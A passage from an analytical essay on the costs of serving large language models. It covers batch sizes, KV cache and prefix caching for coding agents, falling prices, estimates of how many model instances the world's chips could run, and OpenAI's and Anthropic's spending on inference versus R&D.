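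Others have reached similar speeds with open-source software. On 96 H100s, LMSYS processed 52,300 input tokens and generated 22,300 output tokens per second per node. Its inputs were only 2,000 tokens long, while DeepSeek's conversations averaged almost 5,000, so its higher output speed does not mean its system was better. vLLM, a project that develops serving software, reports 2,200 tokens per second per H200, while *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gives 1,850 per H800 for DeepSeek. A company that hasn't trained its own model can therefore get most of the benefit of large batches.

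Even DeepSeek's system ran far below the limits of its chips. If the arithmetic on the weights were the only work, an H800 could write about 27,000 tokens per second. The calculation behind b* leaves out attention, communication and fixed delays, which together matter a great deal.

### DeepSeek's theoretical margin

DeepSeek also published its costs for one day, from noon on 27 February 2025 to noon on the 28th. It used an average of 226.75 nodes, or about 1,800 chips, which cost $87,072 at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. They handled 608 billion input tokens and 168 billion output tokens. The system could fetch stored KV cache entries for 56% of the input instead of computing them again.

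If every token had sold at R1's list price, DeepSeek would have taken in $562,027. The profit would have been 545% of the cost, or about 85% of the revenue. The disclosed figures are at least consistent with each other. At the stated speeds per node, the day's input would need about 95 nodes and the output about 131, which adds up to the reported average.

DeepSeek's real revenue was much lower because V3 was cheaper than R1, the company discounted its prices at night, and it charged for only some of its services. The costs also omit research and training, as Bloomberg's *DeepSeek reveals theoretical 545% profit margins on its AI models* (2025) points out, so the margin leaves out all of F. DeepSeek counted chips only while they were serving users, and at night it moved some of them to research and training. A company without such work would have to pay for idle chips. Renting all 278 nodes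 used at the peak for the whole day would have cost about $107,000 and reduced the margin to 426%.

The disclosure is better evidence of cost than of profit. By its figures, serving a large model costs about 11 cents per million tokens, counting input and output together. The break-even example used $2, for a leading model whose real cost is not public. With DeepSeek's cost instead, the developer in that example would have to sell about 440 trillion tokens rather than 520 trillion to recover its $5 billion, a reduction of only about 15%.

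### When more users stop lowering the cost

Once a replica has reached its critical batch size, the operator can send further requests to a second one, as Erdil advises. The second replica costs as much as the first and serves as many users, so the cost per token stays the same.

The choice is less clear when there are slightly too many requests for one replica. Suppose there are 1,000 requests and each rack has a critical batch size of 870. One rack would give each user 667 tokens per second at the lowest possible cost. Two racks with 500 requests each would give each user about 890, but each token would cost 49% more because neither rack would reach the critical size. With 50,000 requests the problem disappears, since 57 racks can each run very close to the critical size.

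Pope's numbers suggest that a provider can reach this point with a fairly small share of the market. A batch of 2,000 requests running at about 64 steps per second produces about 128,000 tokens per second. He recalls Google announcing hundreds of millions of tokens per second for its Gemini models, about a thousand times as much. A provider with a tenth of Gemini's traffic could therefore fill about a hundred such systems, and growing to Gemini's size would bring no further savings from batching.

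Very large providers may still have an advantage, because the critical batch size depends on the model's design. Pope notes that a developer with more users can choose a sparser model, which does less arithmetic per token but needs a larger batch. In an older experiment he cites, a model with 64 experts that used 370 million weights per token performed as well as a dense model with 1.3 billion weights. It did less than a third of the arithmetic but had many more weights in total. Developers can't keep making models sparser indefinitely, because the extra weights take up memory and a rack's fast links connect a limited number of chips.

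For a given model, however, batching stops producing further savings at a much lower level of use than spreading the training cost does. The lightest workload in the $5 billion model example was 90 million requests per day. If they arrived evenly and the model were the size of Kimi K2.6, fewer than three racks could serve them all at Epoch AI's realistic speed. At that level of use, the training cost still came to $50 per million tokens.

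## What does each extra conversation cost?

In a full batch, each conversation's portion of the shared cost is very small. The chips also do some work separately for each conversation, and adding other users doesn't make that work cheaper.

Part of the cost of each extra conversation is arithmetic. Each token takes two operations for every weight it uses, or 64 billion FLOP with Kimi K2.6. A GB200 rack at full speed would do this arithmetic for a million tokens in 0.09 seconds. The rack costs 4 cents a second at $2 per chip-hour, so the arithmetic costs about a third of a cent per million tokens, or half a cent at the 65% of full speed that Epoch AI inferred from benchmarks. With the same model and chips, grouping requests cannot reduce the cost below this floor.

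Moonshot charges $4 per million output tokens for its model Kimi K2.6, and Epoch AI guesses that this is close to what they cost to produce. Fixed delays, idle chips and the KV cache explain some of the gap, and the KV cache's share grows with the length of the conversation.

### The cost of reading the cache

Let W be the size of the weights in bytes, k the bytes of cache per token of context, and L the number of tokens in the context. As before, b is the batch size and B the memory bandwidth. The time spent on reading, per output token, is then

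reading time per token = W/(bB) + kL/B

A larger batch reduces the first term, which is for the weights. It doesn't reduce the second term, which is for the conversation's own cache, because that term doesn't contain b.

For Kimi K2.6, W is 500 gigabytes and k is 35 kilobytes. During the contract summary, each cache averages about 300 megabytes, so it would take about 1,700 conversations for the rack to spend as long reading caches as reading weights. With a typical coding agent's context of 142,000 tokens, each cache is 5 gigabytes, and it takes only 100 conversations to reach that point.

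Reading that 5-gigabyte cache takes 8.6 microseconds per output token, about a hundred times as long as the arithmetic on the weights. This adds 34 cents to the cost per million output tokens on ideal hardware, and over a dollar if the hardware reaches 30% of its stated bandwidth, as Epoch AI found in practice.

The caches also fill the memory. The rack has 12.9 terabytes left after the weights are loaded, enough for about 2,600 of these long contexts. At that number, each step would read the entire memory, which takes 23 milliseconds at full bandwidth and limits each agent to 43 tokens per second.

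### Longer inputs and the critical batch size

In Epoch AI's model, the critical batch size falls from 869 requests at 8,000 input tokens to 130 at 25,000. Attention compares each input token with the others, so its arithmetic grows with the square of the input length, while the cache grows only in proportion to the length. As inputs get longer, it therefore takes fewer users to fully occupy the arithmetic units.

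Batching also saves less when the critical batch size is smaller. The figure of 130 implies that each request with 25,000 input tokens takes about 8 milliseconds of rack time, compared with 1.5 milliseconds for the contract summary. Batching can then lower the ideal cost of a request about 100-fold instead of 580-fold.

Epoch AI also estimated output at three input lengths, allowing for realistic losses and requiring at least 35 tokens per second for each user. The table is based on Epoch AI's realistic speed for one rack, scaled by the ratios between those estimates. Each request produces 1,000 output tokens.

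| Input tokens | KV cache per request | Output relative to the first row | Cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0.28 GB | 1 | 0.01 cents |
| 25,000 | 0.9 GB | 0.3 | 0.03 cents |
| 128,000 | 4.5 GB | 0.025 | 0.4 cents |

The longest input is 16 times the length of the shortest, and the request costs 40 times as much.

Pope appears to contradict this in his Dwarkesh Podcast lecture, where he says that counting the KV cache should make the best batch larger, because reading the cache leaves less bandwidth for the weights. But he is describing chips that only write output, whereas Epoch AI's rack also processes the input. On a rack that only writes output, Epoch AI's lower figure for the arithmetic implies that reading a conversation's cache takes longer than doing its arithmetic. Adding conversations therefore never makes arithmetic the limit, because the operator first runs out of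 memory or of users willing to wait.

### Agents that work for hours

An agent usually works in many short steps. It reads a file, runs a test or searches the web, and the result becomes part of its context for the next step. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens and the agent takes 200 steps. It ends with 200,000 tokens of context, but the inputs of all its requests add up to

1,000 × (1 + 2 + ... + 200) = 20.1 million tokens

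At Claude Fable 5.2's full input price of $8 per million tokens, all the input tokens would cost $161. Only 200,000 of them are new, and those would cost $1.60.

Requests from real agents also contain much more input than output. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets* describes a benchmark based on 393 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The median request has 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens, or about 320 input tokens for each output token, compared with 8 in the contract summary.

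Prefix caching avoids most of the repeated work. The server keeps the KV cache from one step to the next and runs prefill only on what the agent has added. By Epoch AI's formulas, processing 142,000 tokens from scratch would take roughly 100 milliseconds of rack time, mostly for attention. If the server can reuse 95% of the cache, processing the new input takes about 5 milliseconds. Reading the cache while generating 444 tokens takes about 4 milliseconds more, which prefix caching doesn't remove.

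While the agent waits for a test to finish, its cache still takes up memory. The cache's five gigabytes are 1/2,600 of the rack's free memory, and that share costs about 5.5 cents an hour. Rebuilding the cache costs about 0.4 cents, so if other requests need the space, keeping it for more than four or five minutes costs more than discarding and rebuilding it. Operators can also move it to the server's ordinary memory or to solid-state drives, which are slower but cost much less.

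The gains from this can be large. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that one such change to the serving program vLLM raised output by 82% compared with recomputing whatever no longer fitted in fast memory. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes an eight-hour test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius. Shared solid-state storage raised the output of a server running 512 coding sessions 3.7-fold. Without that storage, the server spent 60% of its prefill work on text it had already processed. WEKA sells this kind of storage, so the test probably shows it under favourable conditions.

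### Why only identical models can share a cache

A model computes keys and values by multiplying by its weights, so models with different weights get different results for the same text and generally can't use each other's stored keys and values. Prefix caching therefore gives identical copies a saving in addition to the shared reading of the weights.

Suppose a company begins every conversation with 10,000 tokens of instructions. Prefilling these takes about 1.3 milliseconds, so repeating it each time would nearly double the cost of a conversation the size of the contract summary. One shared model has to process the instructions only once, but if each user had a different model, every model would have to process them itself.

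Most reuse in agent work, however, comes from an agent returning to its own earlier context. SemiAnalysis deliberately prevents unrelated sessions in its benchmark from sharing anything, so nearly all reuse there is of this kind, and servers still find above 90% of input tokens in their cache (the hit rate). A model with a single user would benefit just as much from this reuse.

Switching models during a session takes much more compute, though. If an agent with 142,000 tokens of context passes its next step to a different model, that model has to process the whole context, which takes about 100 milliseconds of rack time instead of 5. Switching to a cheaper model is worthwhile only if it saves more than this on the steps it takes over.

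Even when the copies are identical, a cache only helps if the request reaches the chips that hold it. In one of the AgentX tests, Quilici and colleagues found a cache hit rate of 29% where 96% was possible. Each group of chips held its own quarter of the cache, and a session that arrived at the wrong group had to start again. An agent may also start sub-agents to handle parts of a task. These begin with new contexts, arrive in bursts and can push the main agent's cache out of memory.

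### Reducing the private work

Developers can design a model to need a smaller cache. Kimi K2.6 uses multi-head latent attention, which stores one compressed list of numbers per token at each layer instead of full keys and values. It needs about 35 kilobytes per token, while Llama 3 70B, a much smaller model without this compression, needs about 164 at the same precision (8 heads × 80 layers × 128 numbers × 2). But Epoch AI estimates that the method triples or quadruples the arithmetic of attention during decode, which is usually worthwhile because the arithmetic units would otherwise be waiting for memory.

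Other designs read less of the earlier conversation. With sparse attention, each new token uses only a selection of the earlier ones. Pope says that in some of DeepSeek's published designs, the amount read grows with the square root of the context length, so a context four times as long needs twice as much reading. Some layers in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 keep a record that stays the same size however long the conversation is.

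Chunked prefill, which processes new input in the gaps that decode leaves, lowers the cost without changing the model. It works less well with long inputs because attention has to run separately for each conversation, and long inputs can also delay other users' answers. Quilici and colleagues report that when engineers made the serving program SGLang alternate more strictly between prefill and decode, output in an AgentX test rose by 141%, but the median wait for a first token increased from 36.5 to 59 seconds.

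Speculative decoding reduces a cost that batching can't. The guessed tokens all belong to the same conversation, so they share a reading of its KV cache as well as of the weights. Suppose a draft model guesses four tokens and each guess has an 80% chance of being right if the ones before it were. The main model always contributes one token of its own, so the expected number per pass is

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ = 3.4

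Epoch AI puts the real gain from speculative decoding at about threefold for decode at a fixed batch size. The gain for the whole system is only 1.6 to 2 times, because the method doesn't speed up prefill. It also doesn't help once arithmetic is the limit, since the chips do the full calculation even for wrong guesses. For the rack with 2,600 agents, it could determine whether the service is usable. With realistic losses, each agent would get about 12 tokens per second without it and 36 with it.

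### What prices reveal about costs

Claude Fable 5.2's price per output token is five times its price per input token. DeepSeek's accounts for one day in February 2025 suggest that the costs of serving the two differ by a similar ratio. Dividing the number of nodes used to process input and to generate output by the tokens each group handled shows that an output token took about five times as much hardware as an input token.

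DeepSeek's list prices for R1 at the time were $2.19 per million output tokens, 55 cents per million for new input and 14 cents per million for cached input. Cached input was cheaper because it needed no prefill, but the company still had to store the cache entries and move them back to the chips. More recent prices follow a similar pattern. Epoch AI calculates that $300 buys about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6, along with 25 times as much input, if 80% of the input comes from the cache. Output costs $4 per million tokens, so the input averages 32 cents per million, about a twelfth as much.

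Some providers charge a higher rate per token for very long prompts, possibly because their costs rise faster than the prompt's length. Based on the table of input lengths, a provider's cost for the input would rise 40-fold between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. At a flat price per token, its revenue from the input would rise only 16-fold, so the rate would have to be 2.5 times as high for revenue to keep up. The difference would be smaller with prefix caching.

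Providers also offer discounts to customers who can wait until chips are free, often overnight. Pope's analysis implies that larger batches can't explain much of this discount. Once the batch is large, nearly all of a request's cost comes from its own arithmetic and cache reading, which waiting doesn't reduce. The discount makes more sense as a way to use chips the provider has to pay for even when demand is low.

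Customers can also pay for speed. Some coding services offer a fast mode that costs six times as much and writes 2.5 times as quickly, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast lecture. Pope attributes most of the difference to batch size. The cost of a token is the rent for one step divided by the number of requests that share it:

cost ratio = batch ratio / speed ratio

If the price follows the cost, then 6 = batch ratio / 2.5, and the provider puts one fifteenth as many requests in each step. This is a rough inference, because the provider may also use more speculative decoding or earn a higher margin on customers who want faster responses. Smaller batches can increase speed only so far, because even an almost empty step has to read the weights the request needs.

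MLPerf benchmark figures reported by Nexithon Technologies show a similar trade-off for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, the successor to its GB300 rack. Raising the number of simultaneous requests from five to 1,536 cut each user's speed from 161 tokens per second to 32, but increased total output 61-fold. At the higher load, one user in ten also waited more than nine seconds for the first token, so a provider of live chat could not run the system at its cheapest setting.

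### Measuring agent workloads

Most older benchmarks used separate requests of a fixed size, such as 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. They are of little use for estimating the cost of serving agents, which depends on how much cache the chips can keep and how quickly they can retrieve it.

AgentX, the third version of SemiAnalysis' InferenceX benchmark, replays the lengths and timing of real coding sessions. Quilici and colleagues used it to compare servers running DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights. A server with eight B300 chips kept about 43 million tokens of cache in fast memory while handling 384 agents, and 91% of the input was already in that cache. A server with eight B200 chips kept 22 million tokens while handling 196 agents, and 73% of the input was already cached. The B300 has 50% more memory but can hold almost twice as much cache, because the weights take up the same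 space on both.

Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion about hardware with its Inference Performance Index, which Li introduced in November 2026 in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. The index covers memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Nexithon Technologies reports that a GB300 scores roughly 25 times as high as an H100 for agent work, although it does only 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second. Chips in a 72-chip rack also score 1.9 times as high as nearly identical chips in groups of eight.

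The rack isn't always the cheaper option. For MiniMax M3, which has 432 billion weights, Quilici and colleagues found that eight-chip servers produced more output per dollar than racks. The racks cost more, and the software that directs requests to them had become a bottleneck. A smaller model also gains less from having 72 chips connected by fast links.

Chip makers report even larger improvements. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports Nvidia's own measurement that Vera Rubin lowers the cost of a token 35-fold compared with the GB300 on coding agents. Nvidia sells both systems, and the ratio depends heavily on the speed at which they are compared. A system near its maximum speed has to run tiny batches, which makes each token expensive, so a faster system can look dozens of times cheaper at that speed and much less so at others. *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in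 AgentX Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Amazon's chip delivered up to 2.28 times as much per dollar as the GB300 but took longer to produce the first token.

### The falling price of a given ability

The marginal cost of running one model on one set of chips only partly determines what customers pay, because they can switch to a newer model that does the same work for less. The 47% quarterly fall in the price of a given benchmark score amounts to a 13-fold fall per year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which in January 2025 could score 75% on a difficult science exam for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question.

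The rate at which prices fall varies with the task and with time. Roodman and Bye found yearly falls of 7- to 10-fold for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. The price of reaching a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold per year when a model first reaches it, but at 4.7-fold per year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. Another summary by Epoch AI gives a range of 9- to 900-fold per year, depending on the level of performance.

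Other methods produce much smaller figures. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses about 21,000 posted prices for 3,208 models. Adjusted for quality, prices fell by about half per year, while the price of the same model fell by only about 10%. Roodman and Bye track the cheapest way to reach a given score, while Zhu's index covers more of the market, including models that few cost-conscious customers would choose. Zhu's result also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Excluding those whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly changed the models' ranking, but it changed the yearly rate by 0.49 log points, two thirds of the main estimate of 0.73.

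Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because newer models use more tokens per task. That price may be the most relevant figure for someone paying an agent to fix a program, although the tasks people give agents have also become harder.

Better chips explain only a small part of the 13-fold fall. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that performance per dollar of chip spending has risen by 49% a year since 2023, which leaves a factor of almost nine to be explained by better models, better serving software and lower margins. The price of the same model has fallen only slightly, which suggests that customers get most of the reduction by switching to a new one. Some of the fall in marginal cost therefore comes from more spending on training, which the new model's developer has to recover.

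## How many instances can the world's chips run?

When a developer finishes training a model, the chips that trained it are free for other work. The size of that cluster gives a first estimate of how many instances could run at once.

Let N be the number of weights each token uses, D the number of training tokens and t the length of the training run in seconds. Serving takes 2N FLOP per token. Training takes about 6N, because the chips process each token as they would in serving and then do about twice as much work again to calculate how each weight should change. The whole run takes 6ND FLOP, so the cluster performs 6ND/t FLOP per second. An instance that processes r tokens per second needs 2Nr FLOP per second, and therefore

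instances = (6ND/t) / (2Nr) = 3D/(t × r)

Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The training cluster could then run about 520,000 instances at 10 tokens per second each.

The number of copies that a model's training hardware can run does not depend on the model's size. A model ten times as large needs ten times as much arithmetic for each token it serves, but training it on the same text in the same 100 days also takes ten times as much computing power.

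*Counting AGIs*, a 2024 essay, quotes a similar figure for GPT-4 of about 300,000 copies, each producing 10 words per second. That speed is about 13 tokens per second, at which the formula gives 390,000 instances for the example model.

### Utilisation, reinforcement learning and context

Chips usually reach lower utilisation in serving than in training, but the formula assumes the two are equal. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) assumes 5% to 30% utilisation for inference. If the cluster trained at 40%, that range reduces the 520,000 instances to between 65,000 and 390,000. Serving at 8 bits after training at 16 can double the count.

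Reinforcement learning complicates the calculation because D no longer measures all the training. Suppose the developer adds reinforcement learning that takes as many FLOP as the training on text. As in the earlier cost example, the chips reach 25% utilisation when training on text and 10% during both reinforcement learning and serving. Without reinforcement learning, the cluster could run 208,000 instances. To fit both kinds of training into 100 days, the developer would need 3.5 times as many chips, which could run 730,000 instances. If it kept the original cluster and trained for 350 days, the count would stay at 208,000.

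Developers may soon do most of their training this way. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, projects that the stages after general training on text will grow from 40% of the leading company's training compute in 2024 to 95% by late 2027. If they do, it is safer to start from the cluster's actual speed and divide by 2Nr.

Context makes the largest difference. In the formula, r includes input tokens, so an instance that reads eight tokens for each one it writes must process 90 tokens per second to write 10. That alone reduces the number of instances from 520,000 to 58,000. The formula also leaves out attention and KV cache reads.

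Kimi K2.6 allows a more complete check. Training a model with 32 billion active weights on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days would take about 170 GB200 chips, or 2.3 racks, at 8-bit precision and 40% utilisation. At Epoch AI's realistic speeds, those racks could serve about 93,000 instances, each writing 10 tokens per second, if each request had 8,000 input tokens, or about 2,300 if each request had 128,000.

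### Karnofsky's several hundred million copies

Holden Karnofsky estimated a far larger number in *AI could defeat all of us combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes. The computing used to create the first human-level AI, he wrote, could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. That would be more than a thousand times as many copies as Google or Intel had employees. By human-level, he meant able to do anything a person can do when working remotely from a computer.

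The example model's training compute would run only 143,000 instances for a year at 10 tokens per second. If Karnofsky's "several hundred million" means 300 million, his figure is about 2,100 times as high.

The difference comes from how much training Karnofsky assumed. He used a report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, which estimated the computing needed to train human-level AI partly by comparison with the brain. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a common estimate for the brain, running 300 million copies for a year takes about 10³¹ FLOP. That is 100,000 times the 10²⁶ FLOP that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below in training. If human-level AI needs much less training than Karnofsky assumed, the computing used for one training run will run fewer copies, unless each copy also needs much less computing to run. With 10²⁶ FLOP and a model that takes 200 billion FLOP per token, a developer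 could run about 1.6 million copies for a year at 10 tokens per second.

It is also unclear whether a developer would use its chips this way. A developer that rents chips has to pay for them again after training, although investors would probably provide the money for a model that could do most remote work. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* questions the assumption that a company would train a digital AI researcher on a large cluster and then run millions of instances there. AI researchers also need chips for their experiments, and customers compete for the same capacity.

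### A million copies at 50 times human speed

Dean's forecast accounts for this competition. In late 2027, the leading company in the scenario devotes 35% of its computing to experiments and only 6% to running AI researchers. Dean expects that 6% to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words per second. The forecast's more detailed table lists 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second for the last quarter of 2027. Dean counts copies by multiplying the number of replicas by the batch size, so they are instances in the sense used here.

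The company could choose to run more copies at a lower speed. Dean calculates this for 1,000 units of a hypothetical inference chip, each with 17.8 terabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 720 terabytes per second. One such unit is comparable to a whole rack today. A model with 10 trillion weights takes up 5 terabytes at half a byte per weight. With some memory set aside for other purposes, each unit has room for the caches of 440 instances with 20,000 tokens of context each, so the 1,000 units can run 440,000 instances, each at 45 tokens per second.

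At the other extreme, the company spreads each replica over ten units and gives it only ten instances. It can then run 1,000 instances at 1,350 tokens per second each. Each instance is 30 times as fast, but total output falls from about 20 million tokens per second to 1.35 million. A count of instances is therefore of little use unless it also gives their speed.

So far, the hardware part of the forecast has been close. Dean measures computing in H100-equivalents, each the arithmetic capacity of one Nvidia H100. He expected the leading company to use an average of 1 million in 2025 and the world to have 18 million by the end of that year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI went from about 400,000 to 1.7 million during 2025. By year-end, chip makers had sold about 20 million worldwide, and perhaps 16 million were in operation. The rest is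 much more speculative. Dean's count for late 2027 depends on AI research progressing so quickly that a superintelligent model needs only the equivalent of 2 trillion weights.

### The capacity of the world's Blackwell chips

Epoch AI based a worldwide estimate on the 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. These Blackwell-generation chips are enough for 48,000 racks and account for roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI calculated how many tokens they could generate if all of them served Kimi K2.6, with each user receiving at least 35 tokens per second.

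The last column below converts the totals into simultaneous instances by dividing them by 35. Each request produces 1,000 output tokens.

| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per second, all racks | Instances at 35 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million |

The conversion assumes that every instance gets the minimum speed and never pauses. If users wanted 100 tokens per second, the counts would fall to about a third or less. Memory doesn't limit the counts in any of the three rows, because the caches take up at most about 3 terabytes per rack.

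The estimate in the last row is probably too low for agents. Epoch AI treats each request as a single exchange, so the chips have to process all 128,000 input tokens for every 1,000 they write. Quilici and colleagues report that long agent sessions now dominate traffic on commercial servers, and that over 95% of their input can come from the cache. If the chips could skip nearly all of that processing, memory would become the main limit. The 48,000 racks can hold about 170 million caches of this length, but they couldn't read them all fast enough to give every agent 35 tokens per second.

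A June 2026 benchmark also points to a higher figure. AA-AgentPerf, described in Artificial Analysis' *All articles*, replays real coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. According to NVIDIA, the tests used DeepSeek V4 Pro, with speed targets of 20 and 60 tokens per second per agent. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per GB300 chip. At that rate, the GB300s sold by the end of 2025 could run 86 million agents, six times the figure in the last row for both types of chip, though perhaps at a lower speed.

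In the same test, each H200 supported only 1.4 agents. The remaining 60% of the world's computing includes many older chips like the H200, so counting it would add far fewer agents than its share of arithmetic capacity suggests.

Capacity has also grown since then. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. If the 4.6-fold pace held throughout 2026, the 14 million long-context instances would become about 64 million by the end of the year.

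*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates the number of AI chips from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 to 2027, because this memory limits how many chips manufacturers can produce. It then multiplies the number of chips by the number of agents each can run. The result, as reported in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, is 33 to 171 million simultaneous agents using frontier models. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro. Running that many at 57.5 agents per chip would take 33 million GB300s, 22 times as many as Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025.

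These estimates assume the chips do nothing else. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of the computing served paying customers at current prices, revenue would be $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenue kept growing at its recent rate, it would reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, so many of the possible agents may have no paying work.

### Why the estimates differ so much

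Published figures range from under a million to almost two billion instances, mainly because they are for different amounts of hardware. Comparing them requires knowing the total number of tokens and the number of chips each figure is based on.

Denain and colleagues estimated OpenAI's daily token output in 2025 in two ways. First, they put its inference chips at the equivalent of 480,000 H100s, which could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP per day. GPT-5 probably takes 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP per token, so OpenAI could generate roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens per day. Second, they used usage figures. ChatGPT handles about 4 billion messages a day at 4,000 tokens each, and other companies' software adds a quarter as much again, for a total of 20 trillion tokens. Their combined estimate was 19 trillion tokens per day, or 220 million per second.

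| Estimate | H100-equivalents | Tokens per second | Tokens per second per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean, late 2027 | 1 million | 258 million | 260 |
| Denain and colleagues, OpenAI in 2025 | 480,000 | 220 million | 460 |
| Epoch AI, 8,000 input tokens | 8 million | 20 billion | 2,500 |
| Epoch AI, 128,000 input tokens | 8 million | 500 million | 60 |

Estimates of output per unit of hardware differ by a factor of about 40. The highest and lowest both come from Epoch AI's calculation for one model, Kimi K2.6, so context length alone can explain a difference of that size. The other two estimates are for larger models and fall in between. If all 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 had matched OpenAI's rate, they would have produced about 7 billion tokens per second, which is also within Epoch AI's range.

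Dean's count of instances is low because it covers a small part of one company's computing and assumes very fast instances. At 35 tokens per second instead of 430, the same output would supply 7.4 million instances. The real number would be higher, since slower service allows larger batches. Karnofsky's estimate can't go in the table because he based it on FLOP rather than tokens. His number is large because he assumed a vast amount of training.

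### From instances to workers

An instance may do much more or much less work than one person. At 35 tokens per second, an instance running nonstop writes about 3 million tokens a day. The equivalent in days of human work depends on the method used to convert tokens into work, and Denain and colleagues compared several methods.

The first measure is based on the speed of human thought. People think at around 380 words per minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. By this measure, one instance running nonstop equals about 13 workers, and OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day equal 80 million workers.

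Another conversion uses tests by METR, which measures how long people take to do the tasks that AI systems can complete. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for a full working day. At that rate, an instance does the work of 0.4 to 4 people, and OpenAI's output equals the work of 2.4 million to 24 million. This conversion measures work more directly, but it applies only to software tasks. In translation, for example, GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens than a person's thinking would take.

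Denain and colleagues combined the two to get an estimate of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million. An older method they mention divides a company's computing power by that of a human brain. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each brain, OpenAI's chips would equal only about 100,000 workers. Depending on the method, the same chips equal from 100,000 to 80 million workers.

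Applied to the world's Blackwell chips, the two token conversions give equally wide ranges:

| Input tokens per request | Workers at 240,000 tokens a day | Workers at 8 million tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 7.2 billion | 216 million |
| 25,000 | 2.2 billion | 65 million |
| 128,000 | 180 million | 5.4 million |

Li and Bye compare hours instead of tokens. An agent that runs day and night works 168 hours a week, the same number of hours as 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Their 33 to 171 million frontier agents would match the hours of about 140 to 700 million full-time employees, while the United States has an estimated 100 million knowledge workers. This conversion is the easiest to check, but it treats an agent's hour as equal to a person's, regardless of what the agent achieves in it.

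None of these conversions applies to work that the model can't do. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tasks from its own staff's work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that no model met the standard it expects of an employee. Running a million instances doesn't help if the model lacks the necessary skill, but it can help if the model sometimes succeeds and someone can tell which answers are right.

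Large numbers also help less when instances have to work together. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report, summarised by Epoch AI, that even with millions of virtual researchers, progress may depend on how well they can divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. Suppose a project would take one instance 100 days, 20 of which are spent on steps that must be done in sequence. The project will take at least 20 days however many instances work on it. A single instance running ten times as fast would finish in 10 days, so a developer might accept the much lower total output of Dean's faster settings.

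## Is inference overtaking training as an expense?

A chip that is running instances for customers can't run experiments at the same time, so a developer has to divide its computing between selling the current model and building the next one. Financial accounts for two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, became public in 2026 and are better evidence of this division than any forecast. At both companies, R&D still costs far more than serving paying customers. But R&D now includes a lot of inference, and if that is added to the inference for customers, the total may already be half or more of the computing.

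### OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts

*OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) published OpenAI's audited figures, which the Financial Times also verified. Anthropic's equivalent figures are in its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before a planned share sale and updated a week later. In the table, cost of revenue is what a company spent delivering the services it sold, which for an AI developer is mostly inference. R&D includes researchers' pay as well as computing.

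| | OpenAI, 2024 | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.7 billion | $13.1 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | $7.5 billion | $2.4 billion |
| R&D | $7.8 billion | $19.2 billion | $9.7 billion |
| All operating costs | $12.5 billion | $34.0 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Cost of revenue as a share of all costs | 21% | 22% | 14% |
| R&D as a share of all costs | 63% | 56% | 57% |

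OpenAI spent 34 cents on serving customers for every dollar it spent on R&D in 2024, and 39 cents in 2025, so its spending is shifting slowly towards inference. R&D's share of all costs fell mainly because sales and marketing spending grew fivefold, to $5.7 billion.

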